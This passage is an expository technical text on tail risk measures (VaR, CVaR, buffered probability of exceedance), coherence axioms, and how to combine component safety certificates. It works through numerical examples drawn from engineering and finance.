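- one that loses five million with probability one in 100 million, and otherwise nothing.

Treating two loss distributions as equally safe because they have the same conditional value-at-risk means accepting that, within the tail, a probability a million times smaller offsets a loss a million times larger. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence for this reason, and their objection also applies to the average within the tail.

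CVaR limits at several levels can distinguish some of these cases, although a finite number of averages cannot determine the whole tail. At 0.999, the three systems have CVaRs of 5, 10 and 50, so a limit of 20 at that level would exclude only the third. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a designer can impose several such limits at once and still use the minimisation formula for each.

CVaR depends on extreme losses that VaR does not account for. Sarykalin and colleagues therefore warn that if the model of the tail is wrong, decisions based on CVaR can perform worse on new data than those based on VaR.

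How much the extreme tail matters depends on how quickly the probabilities of large losses fall. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derive formulas for many standard distributions in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. For an exponential distribution, CVaR is VaR plus the mean. If the mean is 1, VaR at 0.99 is about 4.6 and CVaR is about 5.6, so we can roughly estimate either one from the other.

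A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability of a loss above x is 1/xᵏ for x ≥ 1, and a smaller k means a heavier tail. For k above 1, CVaR is k/(k − 1) times VaR. At level 0.99, k = 2 gives a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of 20, while k = 1.1 gives about 66 and 724. At k = 1, VaR is 100, but the mean and CVaR are both infinite.

The average of a finite sample is always finite, so the test results alone cannot rule out an infinite CVaR. A finite distribution-free certificate for CVaR therefore needs an upper bound on the loss, whereas VaR can be certified without one.

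## Buffered probability of exceedance

The buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) is the inverse of CVaR. It gives the share of worst outcomes whose average loss equals a chosen threshold. The talk abstract *Buffered Probability of Exceedance (bPOE) Ratings for Synthetic Instruments* gives an example in which the worst 10% of hurricanes cause $50 billion of damage on average, so bPOE at a threshold of $50 billion is 0.1.

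Like the exceedance probability, bPOE is a number between 0 and 1 defined for a given threshold, but it also rises when the losses above the threshold grow. Rockafellar and Royset introduced it for engineering structures under the name "buffered failure probability", with the threshold fixed at zero. *Buffered probability of exceedance* (2018) extended it to any threshold.

### Definition

As the tail mass β shrinks from 1 towards 0, the average of the worst share β rises continuously from the mean loss to the largest possible loss. Every threshold x between these two values therefore corresponds to exactly one tail mass. bPOE at x is the β for which

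CVaR_α(X) = x, where α = 1 − β.

Mafusalov, Shapiro and Uryasev (2015), in *Estimation and Asymptotics for Buffered Probability of Exceedance*, set bPOE to 1 when x is at or below the mean, because the average over all outcomes is then at least x. They set it to 0 when no loss can exceed x.

Buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) has two versions, which differ only when x equals the largest possible loss and that loss has positive probability. Lower bPOE is then 0, and upper bPOE is the probability of that loss. *Higher-Moment Buffered Probability* (Kouri, 2019) describes both versions.

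For system A, the worst share β of outcomes includes all the failures when β is at least 0.005, so its average loss is 0.005 × 10/β, or 0.05/β. Setting this equal to x gives a bPOE of 0.05/x for thresholds from the mean, 0.05, up to 10. The same calculation for system B, whose mean is 50, gives 50/x for thresholds from 50 to 10,000.

| Threshold x | A: P(X > x) | A: bPOE | B: P(X > x) | B: bPOE |
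|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 (upper), 0 (lower) | 0.005 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 10, A's upper bPOE equals P(X ≥ 10) and its lower bPOE equals P(X > 10). B's bPOE is 1 because its mean loss of 50 is above the threshold.

Rockafellar (2015), in *Convexity and Reliability in Engineering Optimization*, states that bPOE at x is at most β exactly when CVaR at level 1 − β is at most x, which parallels the equivalence between the exceedance probability and VaR. A certificate that CVaR at 0.99 is at most 5 is therefore also a certificate that bPOE at 5 is at most 0.01. The equivalence holds for lower bPOE but can fail for upper bPOE at the largest loss. For example, A's CVaR at 0.999 is 10, so the equivalence would require bPOE at 10 to be at most 0.001, but A's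 upper bPOE at 10 is 0.005.

### The formula and the buffer

For any threshold below the largest possible loss,

bPOE = min over a ≥ 0 of E[(a(X − x) + 1)⁺].

The formula follows from the one for CVaR. By that formula, CVaR is at most x exactly when some reserve γ satisfies

γ + E[(X − γ)⁺]/β ≤ x.

Since losses above x are possible, γ must be below x. We can then rearrange the inequality to

β ≥ E[(X − γ)⁺]/(x − γ).

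bPOE is the smallest β for which some γ satisfies this, so it is the minimum of the right-hand side over all γ below x. Substituting a = 1/(x − γ) gives the formula above. The case a = 0 corresponds to an infinitely negative γ, and the expectation is then 1. If x is the largest possible loss, the formula gives upper bPOE.

We can read the expression inside the expectation as a score for each outcome. The score is 0 for losses up to x − 1/a, then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at x and continuing upwards. The exceedance probability is also an average score, but one that steps from 0 to 1 at x. The sloping score is never lower than the step, because it is at least 1 for losses above x and at least 0 everywhere else. Its average is therefore at least P(X > x) for every a, including the a that minimises it. This proves that

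bPOE ≥ P(X > x).

At or above the largest loss, P(X > x) is 0, so the inequality holds there too.

Any choice of a gives an upper bound on both probabilities. If losses are never negative and x is positive, a = 1/x gives Markov's bound, E[X]/x, so bPOE lies between the exceedance probability and this bound. A and B are extreme cases because their bPOE equals Markov's bound at every threshold from the mean up to the largest loss, if we use the upper version of bPOE at the largest loss.

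Mafusalov and colleagues show that the best a is 1/(x − q), where q is VaR at level 1 − bPOE. The sloping score then starts to rise at q. Losses above x average more than x, so the tail must also include milder outcomes, the "buffer", to bring its average down to x. For A at a threshold of 5, the tail consists of the 0.5% of uses that lose 10 and another 0.5% that lose nothing. For B at a threshold of 10, the average is still 50 even when the tail includes every harmless use.

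Replacing the expectation with a sample average gives an estimate of bPOE. Mafusalov and colleagues prove that this estimate is, on average, no higher than the true bPOE, so a certificate must allow for sampling error.

### Designs with equal failure probabilities

Rockafellar and Royset's two designs for bearing a load of 100 have the same failure probability, 4.29 in 10,000, but different bPOEs: 9.65 in 10,000 for the design with triangularly distributed strength and 11.3 in 10,000 for the one with normally distributed strength, whose strength can fall much further below the load.

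The difference comes from the width of the buffers. The triangular density rises linearly from 98.4, so the average of the weakest outcomes lies two-thirds of the way from 98.4 to the strongest of them. For that average to be 100, the tail must extend to a strength of 100.8. The buffer is therefore 0.8 wide, and bPOE is 2.25 times the failure probability. The normal design has more serious failures, so its tail must extend to about 104.2 to offset them, which makes its buffer about five times as wide.

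The ranking agrees with the engineering judgement that smaller shortfalls are preferable, but the two values differ by only 17%. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) gives an example with a smaller difference. It compares two structures with the same strength distribution but different load distributions, chosen so that each structure fails with probability 2.45 in 10,000. The results correspond to bPOEs of about 7.0 and 6.7 in 10,000. Smooth distributions with equal failure probabilities can thus have nearly equal bPOEs, whereas the bPOEs of A and B at a threshold of 1 differ by a factor of 20.

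### How much larger bPOE is

The ratio of bPOE to the exceedance probability depends on the shape of the tail. For an exponential distribution, CVaR is VaR plus the mean, so bPOE at x is the exceedance probability at x minus the mean. That makes it larger by a factor of e, about 2.72, at every threshold from the mean upwards. For a Pareto distribution with index k above 1, CVaR is k/(k − 1) times VaR, so the ratio is

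(k/(k − 1))ᵏ.

Norton and colleagues derive the bPOE formulas behind both ratios. For a standard normal loss, Kouri's table gives exceedance probabilities of 0.15866, 0.02275 and 0.00135 at thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, and bPOEs of 0.38109, 0.05799 and 0.00353.

| Loss distribution | bPOE divided by P(X > x) |
|---|---|
| Uniform, x above the mean | 2 |
| Normal, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the mean | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 |
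| Exponential | 2.7 |
| Pareto, k = 3 | 3.4 |
| Pareto, k = 2 | 4 |
| Pareto, k = 1.1 | 14 |
| System A, x = 1 | 10 |
| System B, x = 1 | 200 |

The Pareto ratio grows without limit as k approaches 1. At k = 1 the mean is infinite, so bPOE is 1 at every threshold. For example, if k = 1 and the smallest loss is 1, a threshold of one million has an exceedance probability of one in a million and a bPOE of 1.

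*Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities* (Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues, 2019) considers losses that are averages of many independent contributions. It shows that, under certain conditions, as the number of contributions grows, bPOE and the exceedance probability shrink at the same exponential rate. This result does not determine the ratio between them for any particular number of contributions.

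The ratio also varies between designs for the same structure. Rockafellar and Royset compare two designs for part of a car that must withstand a side impact. bPOE is 1.9 times the failure probability for one design and 5.1 times for the other. A tester who knows only bPOE therefore cannot recover the failure probability by dividing by a standard factor.

### The smallest bound with convenient properties

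Minimising the exceedance probability is not a convex problem, so Mafusalov and Uryasev, in *Risk-averse chance optimization with buffered probability of exceedance*, propose minimising bPOE instead. Kouri credits them with the result that lower bPOE is the smallest upper bound on the exceedance probability that is closed, quasi-convex and monotone.

A measure is monotone if a system never has a higher value than another system whose losses are always at least as large. It is quasi-convex if a weighted average of two losses, taken in each condition of use, never has a value above the higher of their two values. It is closed if, whenever a sequence of systems all have values of at most β and their losses converge, the limiting system also has a value of at most β. Upper bPOE is not closed. For example, systems that lose 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on with probability 0.005 all have a bPOE of 0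 at a threshold of 10, but their limit is A, which has an upper bPOE of 0.005.

Two copies of A show why no smaller bound works. Suppose they fail in different conditions, each with probability 0.005. Averaging their losses gives a blend that loses 5 with probability 0.01. At a threshold of 4.9, the exceedance probability is 0.005 for each copy but 0.01 for the blend, so it is not quasi-convex. Any upper bound must be at least 0.01 for the blend. If the bound is quasi-convex, it must also be at least 0.01 for one of the copies, and for both if it depends only on the loss distribution.

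A's bPOE at 4.9 is 0.0102, only slightly higher. Blending more copies, with their failures spread over slightly more conditions, closes the gap. The same construction works for other distributions. If a tail's average loss is above x, blending rearranged copies of the system can give every outcome in that tail the average loss. The blend then exceeds x with a probability equal to the tail mass, and bPOE is the limit of the tail masses for which this is possible.

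The argument requires the bound to depend only on the loss distribution, which Kouri's summary leaves implicit. Otherwise, a tester could choose in advance a set of conditions with probability 0.005, then assign 0.005 to every system that exceeds x only in those conditions and 1 to every other system. This rule is also a closed, quasi-convex and monotone upper bound. It assigns B 0.005 if B fails only in the chosen conditions, although B's bPOE at a threshold of 10 is 1.

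### The argument for replacing failure probability

Rockafellar and Royset recommend that engineers limit bPOE instead of the failure probability when they design structures. Their case rests on five claims:

1. The size of a failure matters, and the threshold that defines failure is often somewhat arbitrary.
2. Failure probability does not depend on the size of failures, whereas bPOE does.
3. A design with a bPOE of at most β also has a failure probability of at most β.
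4. Designs that satisfy a bPOE limit are much easier to optimise.
5. The additional cost is modest, and a looser limit can remove it.

*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) motivates the buffered probability of exceedance by analogy, reasoning that if CVaR improves on VaR, one can expect the inverse of CVaR to improve on the inverse of VaR, which is the exceedance probability.

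The claim about the size of failures is convincing for a beam, which may bend slightly too far or collapse. Uryasev and Pertaia (2019), in *How to Supplement the Safety Requirements*, make the same point about nuclear plants. A rule may allow a radiation release above some level once in 10,000 years without limiting the size of that release. They write that, to their knowledge, the Fukushima accident violated no safety requirement.

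A bPOE limit is much easier to compute with than a direct limit on the failure probability, because it is a CVaR limit and the minimisation formula for CVaR applies. Rockafellar and Royset tested this on a truss, a framework of seven metal members under a random load. They minimised the total cross-sectional area of the members, a proxy for cost, using 10,000 simulated cases. The problem became a linear program that a laptop solved in about 19 seconds. An earlier method that limited the failure probability directly took more than an hour.

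| Limit imposed | Cost (mm²) | Failure probability | bPOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability ≤ 0.00135 | 7,859 | 0.00153 | 0.00410 |
| bPOE ≤ 0.00135 | 9,022 | 0.00047 | 0.00135 |
| bPOE ≤ 0.00410 | 7,852 | 0.00154 | 0.00410 |

The earlier method stopped at a design slightly over its limit. Using the same value as a bPOE limit produced a truss that used 15% more material than that design and failed about a third as often. Loosening the bPOE limit to match the earlier design's bPOE produced almost the same truss as the earlier method.

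The speed depends on some of the simulated cases being failures. If none are, the bPOE constraint has no effect and the optimiser finds the cheapest design. Rockafellar and Royset therefore raised the mean load by three standard deviations in their simulations and reweighted the results to compensate.

Norton and colleagues report another advantage of bPOE for choosing investments. For several families of return distributions, including the normal and Student's t, the portfolio with the lowest bPOE at a fixed threshold is the same whichever family the investor assumes, whereas the portfolio with the lowest CVaR at a fixed level depends on the family. This advantage comes from fixing the threshold, so minimising the ordinary exceedance probability has it too. In these families, both probabilities depend on the same standardised distance between the threshold and the centre of the distribution.

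The weakness of the case is that, under the looser limit in the fifth claim, the guarantee in the third no longer ensures that the failure probability meets the original target of 0.00135. A bPOE of at most 0.00410 guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 0.00410. In the truss example, the looser limit produced a failure probability of 0.00154, which exceeds the target.

Uryasev and Pertaia propose multiplying existing probability limits by e as a standard adjustment, so a 5% limit on the exceedance probability becomes a 13.6% limit on bPOE. The new limit is equivalent to the old one for exponential losses, stricter for Pareto losses, and weaker for losses with lighter tails. With uniform losses, for example, a system can meet the new limit and fail 6.8% of the time. Anyone who adopts the new limit but still needs a failure rate of at most 5% has to keep the old limit as well.

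### Objections to the replacement

bPOE is not the frequency of anything that an inspector could count without measuring the losses. At a threshold of 1, A's bPOE is 0.05, but only 0.5% of uses fail. A defender can reply that, for a continuous distribution, bPOE is the frequency of a real event, namely a loss above q. But q depends on the system, so the same bPOE refers to different events in different designs. For A there is no such event at all. The worst 5% consists of the failures and 4.5% of uses chosen arbitrarily from the 99.5% that caused no loss.

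A bPOE limit can also reject a system that meets its failure-rate target. If the target is a failure rate of at most 0.01 at a threshold of 1, A comfortably meets it, but its bPOE is five times the target. The rejection is justified if a loss of 10 is really worse than a loss just above 1, because the failure rate ignores that difference. If both simply count as failures, the operator has to pay for a safety improvement that the target did not require.

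A less obvious problem is that bPOE depends on how well the system performs when it does not fail. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), which applies the idea to structures exposed to random environmental conditions, points out that the failure region alone does not determine the buffered failure probability. The buffer consists of successful outcomes, and better ones bring the tail's average down faster.

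In an example from Uryasev and Pertaia, nine out of 1,000 samples of a ceramic material have zero strength because of a manufacturing flaw. The batch passes a test that allows 1% of samples to fall below a required strength. Under the proposed adjustment, the limit on bPOE would be about 2.7%. If all the sound samples are 1.2 times as strong as required, the weakest 5.4% of the batch have exactly the required strength on average, so bPOE is 5.4% and the batch fails. If the sound samples are instead twice as strong as required, bPOE is 1.8% and the batch passes, despite the same nine flawed samples. For heat-shield tiles, where one broken tile can be catastrophic, the extra strength of the sound tiles does not make up for the flawed ones.

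Rockafellar and Royset acknowledge that bPOE requires estimating an expectation, which can take a lot of computation, and that the optimisation problems can become very large. They also consider it unclear how well bPOE suits design methods based on maximising expected utility.

Later work has mostly moved towards using both measures. Seok, Byun and Song (2023), in *Comparing Conventional and Buffered Failure Probability from the Perspective of Risk-based Decision-Making*, consider the prospects of using them in parallel. Royset, who argued in 2010 for replacing the failure probability, now proposes with Broccardo to report it together with an index derived from bPOE and a description of a typical failure. Limits on both measures can also accept A and reject B, which a limit on the failure rate alone cannot do. At a threshold of 1, a rule that allows a failure rate of at most 0.01 and a bPOE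 of at most 0.1 accepts A, whose values are 0.005 and 0.05, and rejects B because its bPOE is 1.

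## Coherence and the addition of losses

Testers often certify a large system one component at a time and then combine the results. Adding upper bounds on the components' CVaR gives an upper bound on the CVaR of the total loss, but adding upper bounds on their VaR can give a figure below the VaR of the total loss.

### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and call a measure coherent if it has all four. In their work, the risk ρ(X) of a position with loss X is the extra capital that would make the position acceptable to a regulator. For any losses X and Y, any number a and any positive h, the axioms are:

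- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every condition of use, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). Reducing some losses and increasing none cannot raise the figure, and a tester who overstates the losses still gets a valid bound.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a. A known extra loss in every use raises the figure by exactly that loss.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hX) = hρ(X). Measuring losses in cents instead of dollars multiplies the figure by 100.
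- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Bounds on two components add up to a bound on their total loss.

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth. Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR satisfies all four, whether or not the loss distribution has jumps.

### Two components that fail independently

Suppose two independent components each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing. Each has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95, because it loses nothing with probability 0.96. The total loss is 0 with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, 100 with probability 0.0768 and 200 with probability 0.0016. Since 0.9216 is less than 0.95, the total has a VaR of 100.

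The worst 5% of outcomes for each component consists of 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, so its CVaR is 80. The worst 5% for the total consists of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, so the CVaR of the total is 103.2, which is less than the 160 obtained by adding the two components' CVaRs.

| At level 0.95 | Each component | Sum of the two figures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
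| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Expected loss, given a loss of at least VaR | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |

The quantity in the last row, which some authors also call CVaR, is not subadditive either. A tester who adds these figures across components could be wrong by a factor of more than twelve.

VaR also responds strangely when components fail together. If the two components always fail in the same conditions, the total loss is 200 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0. A loss of 200 is now 25 times as likely as it was with independent failures, yet VaR falls from 100 to 0. CVaR rises to 160, the sum of the separate figures. Emmer and colleagues describe the general property: when two losses rise and fall together, the CVaR of their total equals the sum of their separate CVaRs, with no reduction for diversification.

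### Why CVaR is subadditive, and when VaR is

The proof is short if we use the description of CVaR as the highest expected loss under changed probabilities. Let W be any weighting between 0 and 1/β with an average of 1. Then

E[W(X + Y)] = E[WX] + E[WY] ≤ CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y),

because CVaR is the maximum of such expectations for each loss separately. The inequality holds for every allowed W, including the one that gives the CVaR of X + Y. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) derives subadditivity in this way.

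The worst 5% of outcomes for the total is a single set, and no component's average loss over that set can exceed its average loss over its own worst 5%. In the example, each component averages 51.6 over the worst 5% for the total, if the single failures in that set are split evenly between the components, and 80 over its own worst 5%. The proof does not assume independence.

VaR is subadditive when the losses have an elliptical joint distribution and α is at least 0.5. In an elliptical distribution, such as the joint normal, outcomes of equal probability density form ellipses around a common centre. The losses and their sums then have distributions of the same shape that differ only in centre and spread, so the VaR of each is its centre plus the same multiple of its spread. The centre of a sum is the sum of the centres, and its spread is at most the sum of the spreads, so its VaR is at most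 the sum of the VaRs.

The condition concerns the joint distribution of the losses, so it is not enough for each loss to be normal by itself. Wang notes that the elliptical family excludes financial options, insurance losses and credit risks. It also excludes most failures of engineered systems, because an elliptical loss is symmetric about its centre, while the loss from such a system is usually zero and occasionally large.

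### Combining component certificates

For any thresholds s and t,

P(X + Y > s + t) ≤ P(X > s) + P(Y > t).

If the total exceeds s + t, then X must exceed s or Y must exceed t. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Like the CVaR rule, this bound holds however the losses depend on each other.

The VaR of X at tail mass β₁ plus the VaR of Y at tail mass β₂ is an upper bound on the VaR of X + Y at tail mass β₁ + β₂. *Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts, Liu and Wang, 2017) derives this rule and the CVaR rule from one inequality. It covers measures that discard a share of the worst outcomes and average the losses over the next share. When losses are added, the discarded shares add, while the averaged share is the largest of those used for the components. VaR only discards, so its tail masses add. CVaR only averages, so if all components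 use the same tail mass, the bound on the total holds at that tail mass.

The two components above each exceed 0 with probability 0.04, so the total exceeds 0 with probability at most 0.08. The true probability is 0.0784. If the requirement is at level 0.95, the tester has a tail mass of 0.05 to divide between the components. With an equal split of 0.025 each, each component's VaR is 100 and the bound is 200. With 0.04 for one and 0.01 for the other, the bound is 0 + 100 = 100, which equals the total's true VaR and is tighter than the CVaR bound of 160.

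Blanchet, Lam and colleagues combine the two methods in *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020). They divide the tail mass into a part to discard for each component and a common part to average over, and choose the division that gives the lowest bound. Using the whole tail mass for averaging gives the sum of the CVaRs, and using almost none of it gives the sum of the VaRs. They prove that, for any two components, the lowest bound equals the highest possible quantile of the total, up to the choice between the left and right ends of flat stretches of its distribution function. The same is true for more components if their densities decrease in the tail.

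Error probabilities add under all these rules, so a tester who combines n certificates has to give each one an error probability of δ/n to keep the total within δ, just as when comparing several candidate systems.

### The cost with a hundred components

Suppose each of 100 components has a VaR certificate at level 0.99. Their tail masses add up to 1, so the certificates together guarantee nothing about the total loss. To guarantee the total at 0.99, splitting the tail mass of 0.01 equally requires a certificate at 0.9999 for every component. If the tester reports the highest loss in a sample, as in the 59-run nuclear analysis, one component at level 0.99 with δ = 0.05 needs 299 runs. At level 0.9999, with δ also split equally to 0.0005, each of the 100 components needs about 76,000 runs.

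CVaR certificates for the components at level 0.99 would be enough to bound the total's VaR, although a distribution-free certificate requires a loss ceiling for each component. Suppose there are 100 copies of system A, which loses 10 with probability 0.005. Each copy has a CVaR of 5, so the total's CVaR and VaR are both at most 500. The quantile rule with equal tail masses gives a bound of 1,000, which is the loss if every copy fails. No split of the tail mass gives a bound below 980.

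If the copies fail independently, both bounds are far too high, because the total has a VaR of 30 and a CVaR of about 32. But a tester who knows nothing about the dependence cannot guarantee a bound much lower than 500. If 49 randomly chosen copies fail together in 1.02% of uses, and none fail otherwise, each copy still fails with probability 0.005 and the VaR of the total is 490.

Wang gives similar figures at the 0.999 level for losses with a smooth, heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto with k = 2, shifted to start at 0).

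| | 8 components | 56 components |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the VaRs | 245 | 1,715 |
| Highest possible VaR of the total | 465 | 3,454 |
| Sum of the CVaRs | 498 | 3,486 |

Adding the VaRs can understate the VaR of the total by about half. The sum of the CVaRs is never less than the VaR of the total, and here it is only 7% and 1% above the worst-case VaR.

### Combining buffered probabilities

bPOE is monotone, but it fails the other three axioms. It never exceeds 1, so adding 5 to every loss cannot add 5 to it, and multiplying the losses by a large number cannot always multiply it by the same number. It is not subadditive at a fixed threshold either. Two components that always lose 0.6 each have a bPOE of 0 at a threshold of 1, but their total is always 1.2 and has a bPOE of 1. The ordinary exceedance probability fails the same three axioms.

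Quasi-convexity gives a different addition rule. If X and Y have bPOEs of at most β at thresholds x and y respectively, then X + Y has a bPOE of at most β at x + y. Kouri proves quasi-convexity from the fact that the losses with a CVaR of at most x form a convex set. The addition rule also follows from the equivalence between bPOE and CVaR, since X + Y has a CVaR of at most x + y when X and Y have CVaRs of at most x and y.

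A component's bPOE can therefore be higher than its exceedance probability and still give a better bound on the total. At a threshold of 5, system A has an exceedance probability of 0.005 and a bPOE of 0.01. For 100 copies of A, the exceedance rule guarantees that the total exceeds 500 with probability at most 0.5, while the bPOE rule guarantees a probability of at most 0.01.

### The case against requiring subadditivity

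*External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (Kou, Peng and Heyde, 2013) questions whether regulators should insist on subadditivity. It puts more weight on robustness, meaning that small changes in the data or the model should not change the risk figure much. *Risk Measures* (He, Kou and Peng, 2021) develops this argument and recommends replacing CVaR with median shortfall, the median loss in the worst share β of outcomes. Median shortfall is VaR at level (1 + α)/2, so at α = 0.99 it is VaR at 0.995.

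He and colleagues argue, in part, that VaR is subadditive in most situations that matter. The standard counterexamples depend on the level. In the example with two components, VaR violates subadditivity only at levels above 0.9216 and up to 0.96. At 0.97, each component has a VaR of 100 and so does the total. They make the same point about an example from Artzner and colleagues, in which a diversified portfolio has a higher VaR than an undiversified one at 0.95. At 0.99, the diversified portfolio has a VaR of 20,800 and the undiversified one has a VaR of 1,000,000. They also cite results showing that, for many heavy-tailed losses with a finite mean, VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail.

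This is reassuring for a bank with well-studied losses, but it helps a safety tester less, because the tester does not know the failure rates that determine how far is far enough. If each of the two components fails with probability 0.008, the violation occurs at the 0.99 level. Median shortfall has the same problem at different failure probabilities. At α = 0.95 it handles the original example correctly, but if each component fails with probability 0.02, median shortfall is 0 for each component and 100 for the total.

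When losses have an infinite mean, spreading money over many independent risks can increase the danger. He and colleagues conclude that a measure should not reward diversification in such cases. CVaR is infinite for these risks, so it neither rewards diversification nor helps to compare them.

Mergers are another point of dispute. He and colleagues argue that if Barings Bank had made its Singapore unit a separate institution, the unit's bankruptcy in 1995 would not have caused the whole bank to fail. The example shows that connecting two businesses can create new losses. Subadditivity, however, compares X and Y with X + Y, so it does not cover a merged firm whose loss is larger than X + Y.

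*Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* points out that a merger can increase the expected loss not covered by capital, even when the losses add. Suppose two independent firms each lose 100 with probability 0.05 and hold capital equal to CVaR at 0.95, which is 100. Their capital covers every loss. If they merge and hold capital equal to the merged firm's CVaR, which is 105, it does not cover the loss of 200 that occurs with probability 0.0025. This is a good reason not to release capital after a merger, but it does not affect a tester who adds the two CVaRs and reports 200 as an upper bound.

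He and colleagues also point out that the sum of two CVaR estimates may not be an upper bound, since both estimates could be too low. Adding certified upper bounds instead addresses the part of this problem that comes from sampling error. But a valid upper bound can still be too high to be useful. In one of their examples, two option positions largely offset each other and can lose at most $5 together, but their separate margin requirements add up to about $20. A tester who can measure the combined loss directly should do so.

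A theorem reported by He and colleagues is more troubling for coherent safety tests. If a coherent test depends only on the loss distribution and ignores how far successful uses stay below the limit, it can accept only systems that never exceed the limit. Any coherent test that tolerates some failures must therefore give credit for extra margin in successful uses, as bPOE did for the ceramic tiles. A cap on the average excess over the limit avoids this credit but is not positively homogeneous.

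Defenders of CVaR can reply without assuming subadditivity. Wang and Zitikis, in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, derive CVaR from four axioms. The distinctive one, "no reward for concentration", requires that when two losses are both at their worst in the same stress event, the figure for their sum equals the sum of their figures. The others are monotonicity, dependence on the loss distribution alone and a continuity condition. Together, the four axioms imply subadditivity.

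Adding VaRs also creates a practical problem, because a developer can lower the total by splitting a system on paper. Suppose a system loses 100 with probability 0.04, so its VaR at 0.99 is 100. Its developer divides the failure conditions among four nominal components, each of which fails with probability 0.01. Every component now has a VaR of 0, though the system hasn't changed. Embrechts and colleagues show that such splits are optimal for firms that want to minimise the sum of their VaRs. According to He and colleagues, breaking up an institution can still be beneficial because it contains failures, but this nominal split doesn't contain any. The CVaRs of the four components add up to 400, compared with 100 for the undivided system, so the developer gains nothing by splitting if the regulator adds CVaRs.

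### When losses add at all

The dispute matters only if the system's loss is the sum of its components' losses. Repair costs, injuries and radiation doses often add in this way, across the parts of a plant or over repeated uses of one system. In other systems, such as Kouri's example of memory chips made of millions of identical cells, the failure of one component can cause the whole system to fail. The system's loss is then closer to the largest component loss than to the sum.

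For the largest loss, exceedance probabilities add at a single threshold:

P(max(X, Y) > x) ≤ P(X > x) + P(Y > x).

A chip with a million cells has a failure rate of at most 1% if each cell fails with probability at most one in 100 million. Knowing that the cells fail independently would raise this limit by only about 0.5%. Adding CVaRs also gives a valid bound here if losses are never negative, because the largest loss is then at most the sum of the losses, but the bound can be useless. If one failure among 100 copies of system A causes a loss of 10 and further failures add nothing, the total loss never exceeds 10, while the CVaRs add up to 500.

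A system with redundant components fails only if all of them fail, so an upper bound on any one component's failure rate also bounds the system's. Multiplying the rates gives a much lower figure, but a hidden condition shared by all the components can make that figure too low, as can happen with the steps of an agent's task.

Two components can also interact to cause a loss that neither would cause alone. A small gas leak and a spark may each be harmless, but together they can cause an explosion. No rule for combining the separate losses would account for the explosion, so the tester has to run the components together and measure the whole system's loss.

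## Mixed populations and checks against later data

A tester may certify a system separately in two settings, such as daytime and night-time driving, before an operator uses it in both. Each use takes place in only one setting, so the losses from the two settings are not added together as losses from components are. If a share w of uses takes place in setting 1 and the rest in setting 2, the loss from a randomly chosen use has the distribution function F = wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are the distribution functions of loss in each setting.

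### Certificates in a blend

The exceedance probability of the blend is the weighted average of the two exceedance probabilities, so it is never above the larger one. The blend's VaR is also never above the larger of the two VaRs, because F₁ and F₂ are both at least α at that value, and so F is too.

Two certificates for the same failure rate, one for each setting, therefore cover every blend of the two settings with a total error probability of at most 2δ, provided that the system behaves in each setting as it did in the tests. A certificate for a blend does not cover each setting separately. If a system fails in 0.2% of daytime uses and 4% of night-time uses, and 90% of uses are in daytime, its overall failure rate is 0.58%, which meets a 1% limit even though the night-time rate is four times that limit.

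CVaR can be higher in the blend than in either setting. For example, with β = 0.5, a system might always lose 10 in a steady setting, but in an erratic setting lose 20 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing.

| | Steady | Erratic | Even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X > 10) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| VaR at 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Lower bPOE at 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

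In the erratic setting, the worst half of outcomes is split equally between losses of 20 and zeros, so its average is 10. In the blend, losses of 10 from the steady setting replace those zeros. The worst half then consists of losses of 20, with probability 0.125, and losses of 10, with probability 0.375, so its average is 12.5.

The same thing happens at level 0.99. System A and a system that always loses 5 both have a CVaR of 5, but their even blend has a CVaR of 6.25. Replacing A with a system that loses five million with probability one in 100 million raises the blend's CVaR to 7.5.

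If losses are never negative and CVaR is at most c in every setting, the blend's CVaR is at most 2c. Suppose a fraction βᵢ of the uses in setting i fall in the blend's worst share β. If βᵢ is at least β, their losses average at most c, so they contribute at most βᵢc per use in that setting. If βᵢ is smaller, they belong to the setting's own worst share β, which contributes at most βc. In both cases the contribution is at most (βᵢ + β)c. The weighted average of the βᵢ is β, so the blend's whole tail contributes at most 2βc, and dividing by β gives the bound of 2c.

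A tester can get a tighter bound by certifying the expected excess over the same reserve γ in every setting, because the expected excess in a blend is the weighted average of those in its settings. With γ = 10, the expected excess is 0 in the steady setting and 2.5 in the erratic one, so it is 1.25 in the even blend. The minimisation formula gives 10 + 1.25/0.5 = 12.5, which is the blend's exact CVaR. If the proportions are unknown, the larger excess gives a bound of 15 for every blend, although the worst blend, with two-thirds of uses in the erratic setting, has a CVaR of 13.3.

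### Elicitability

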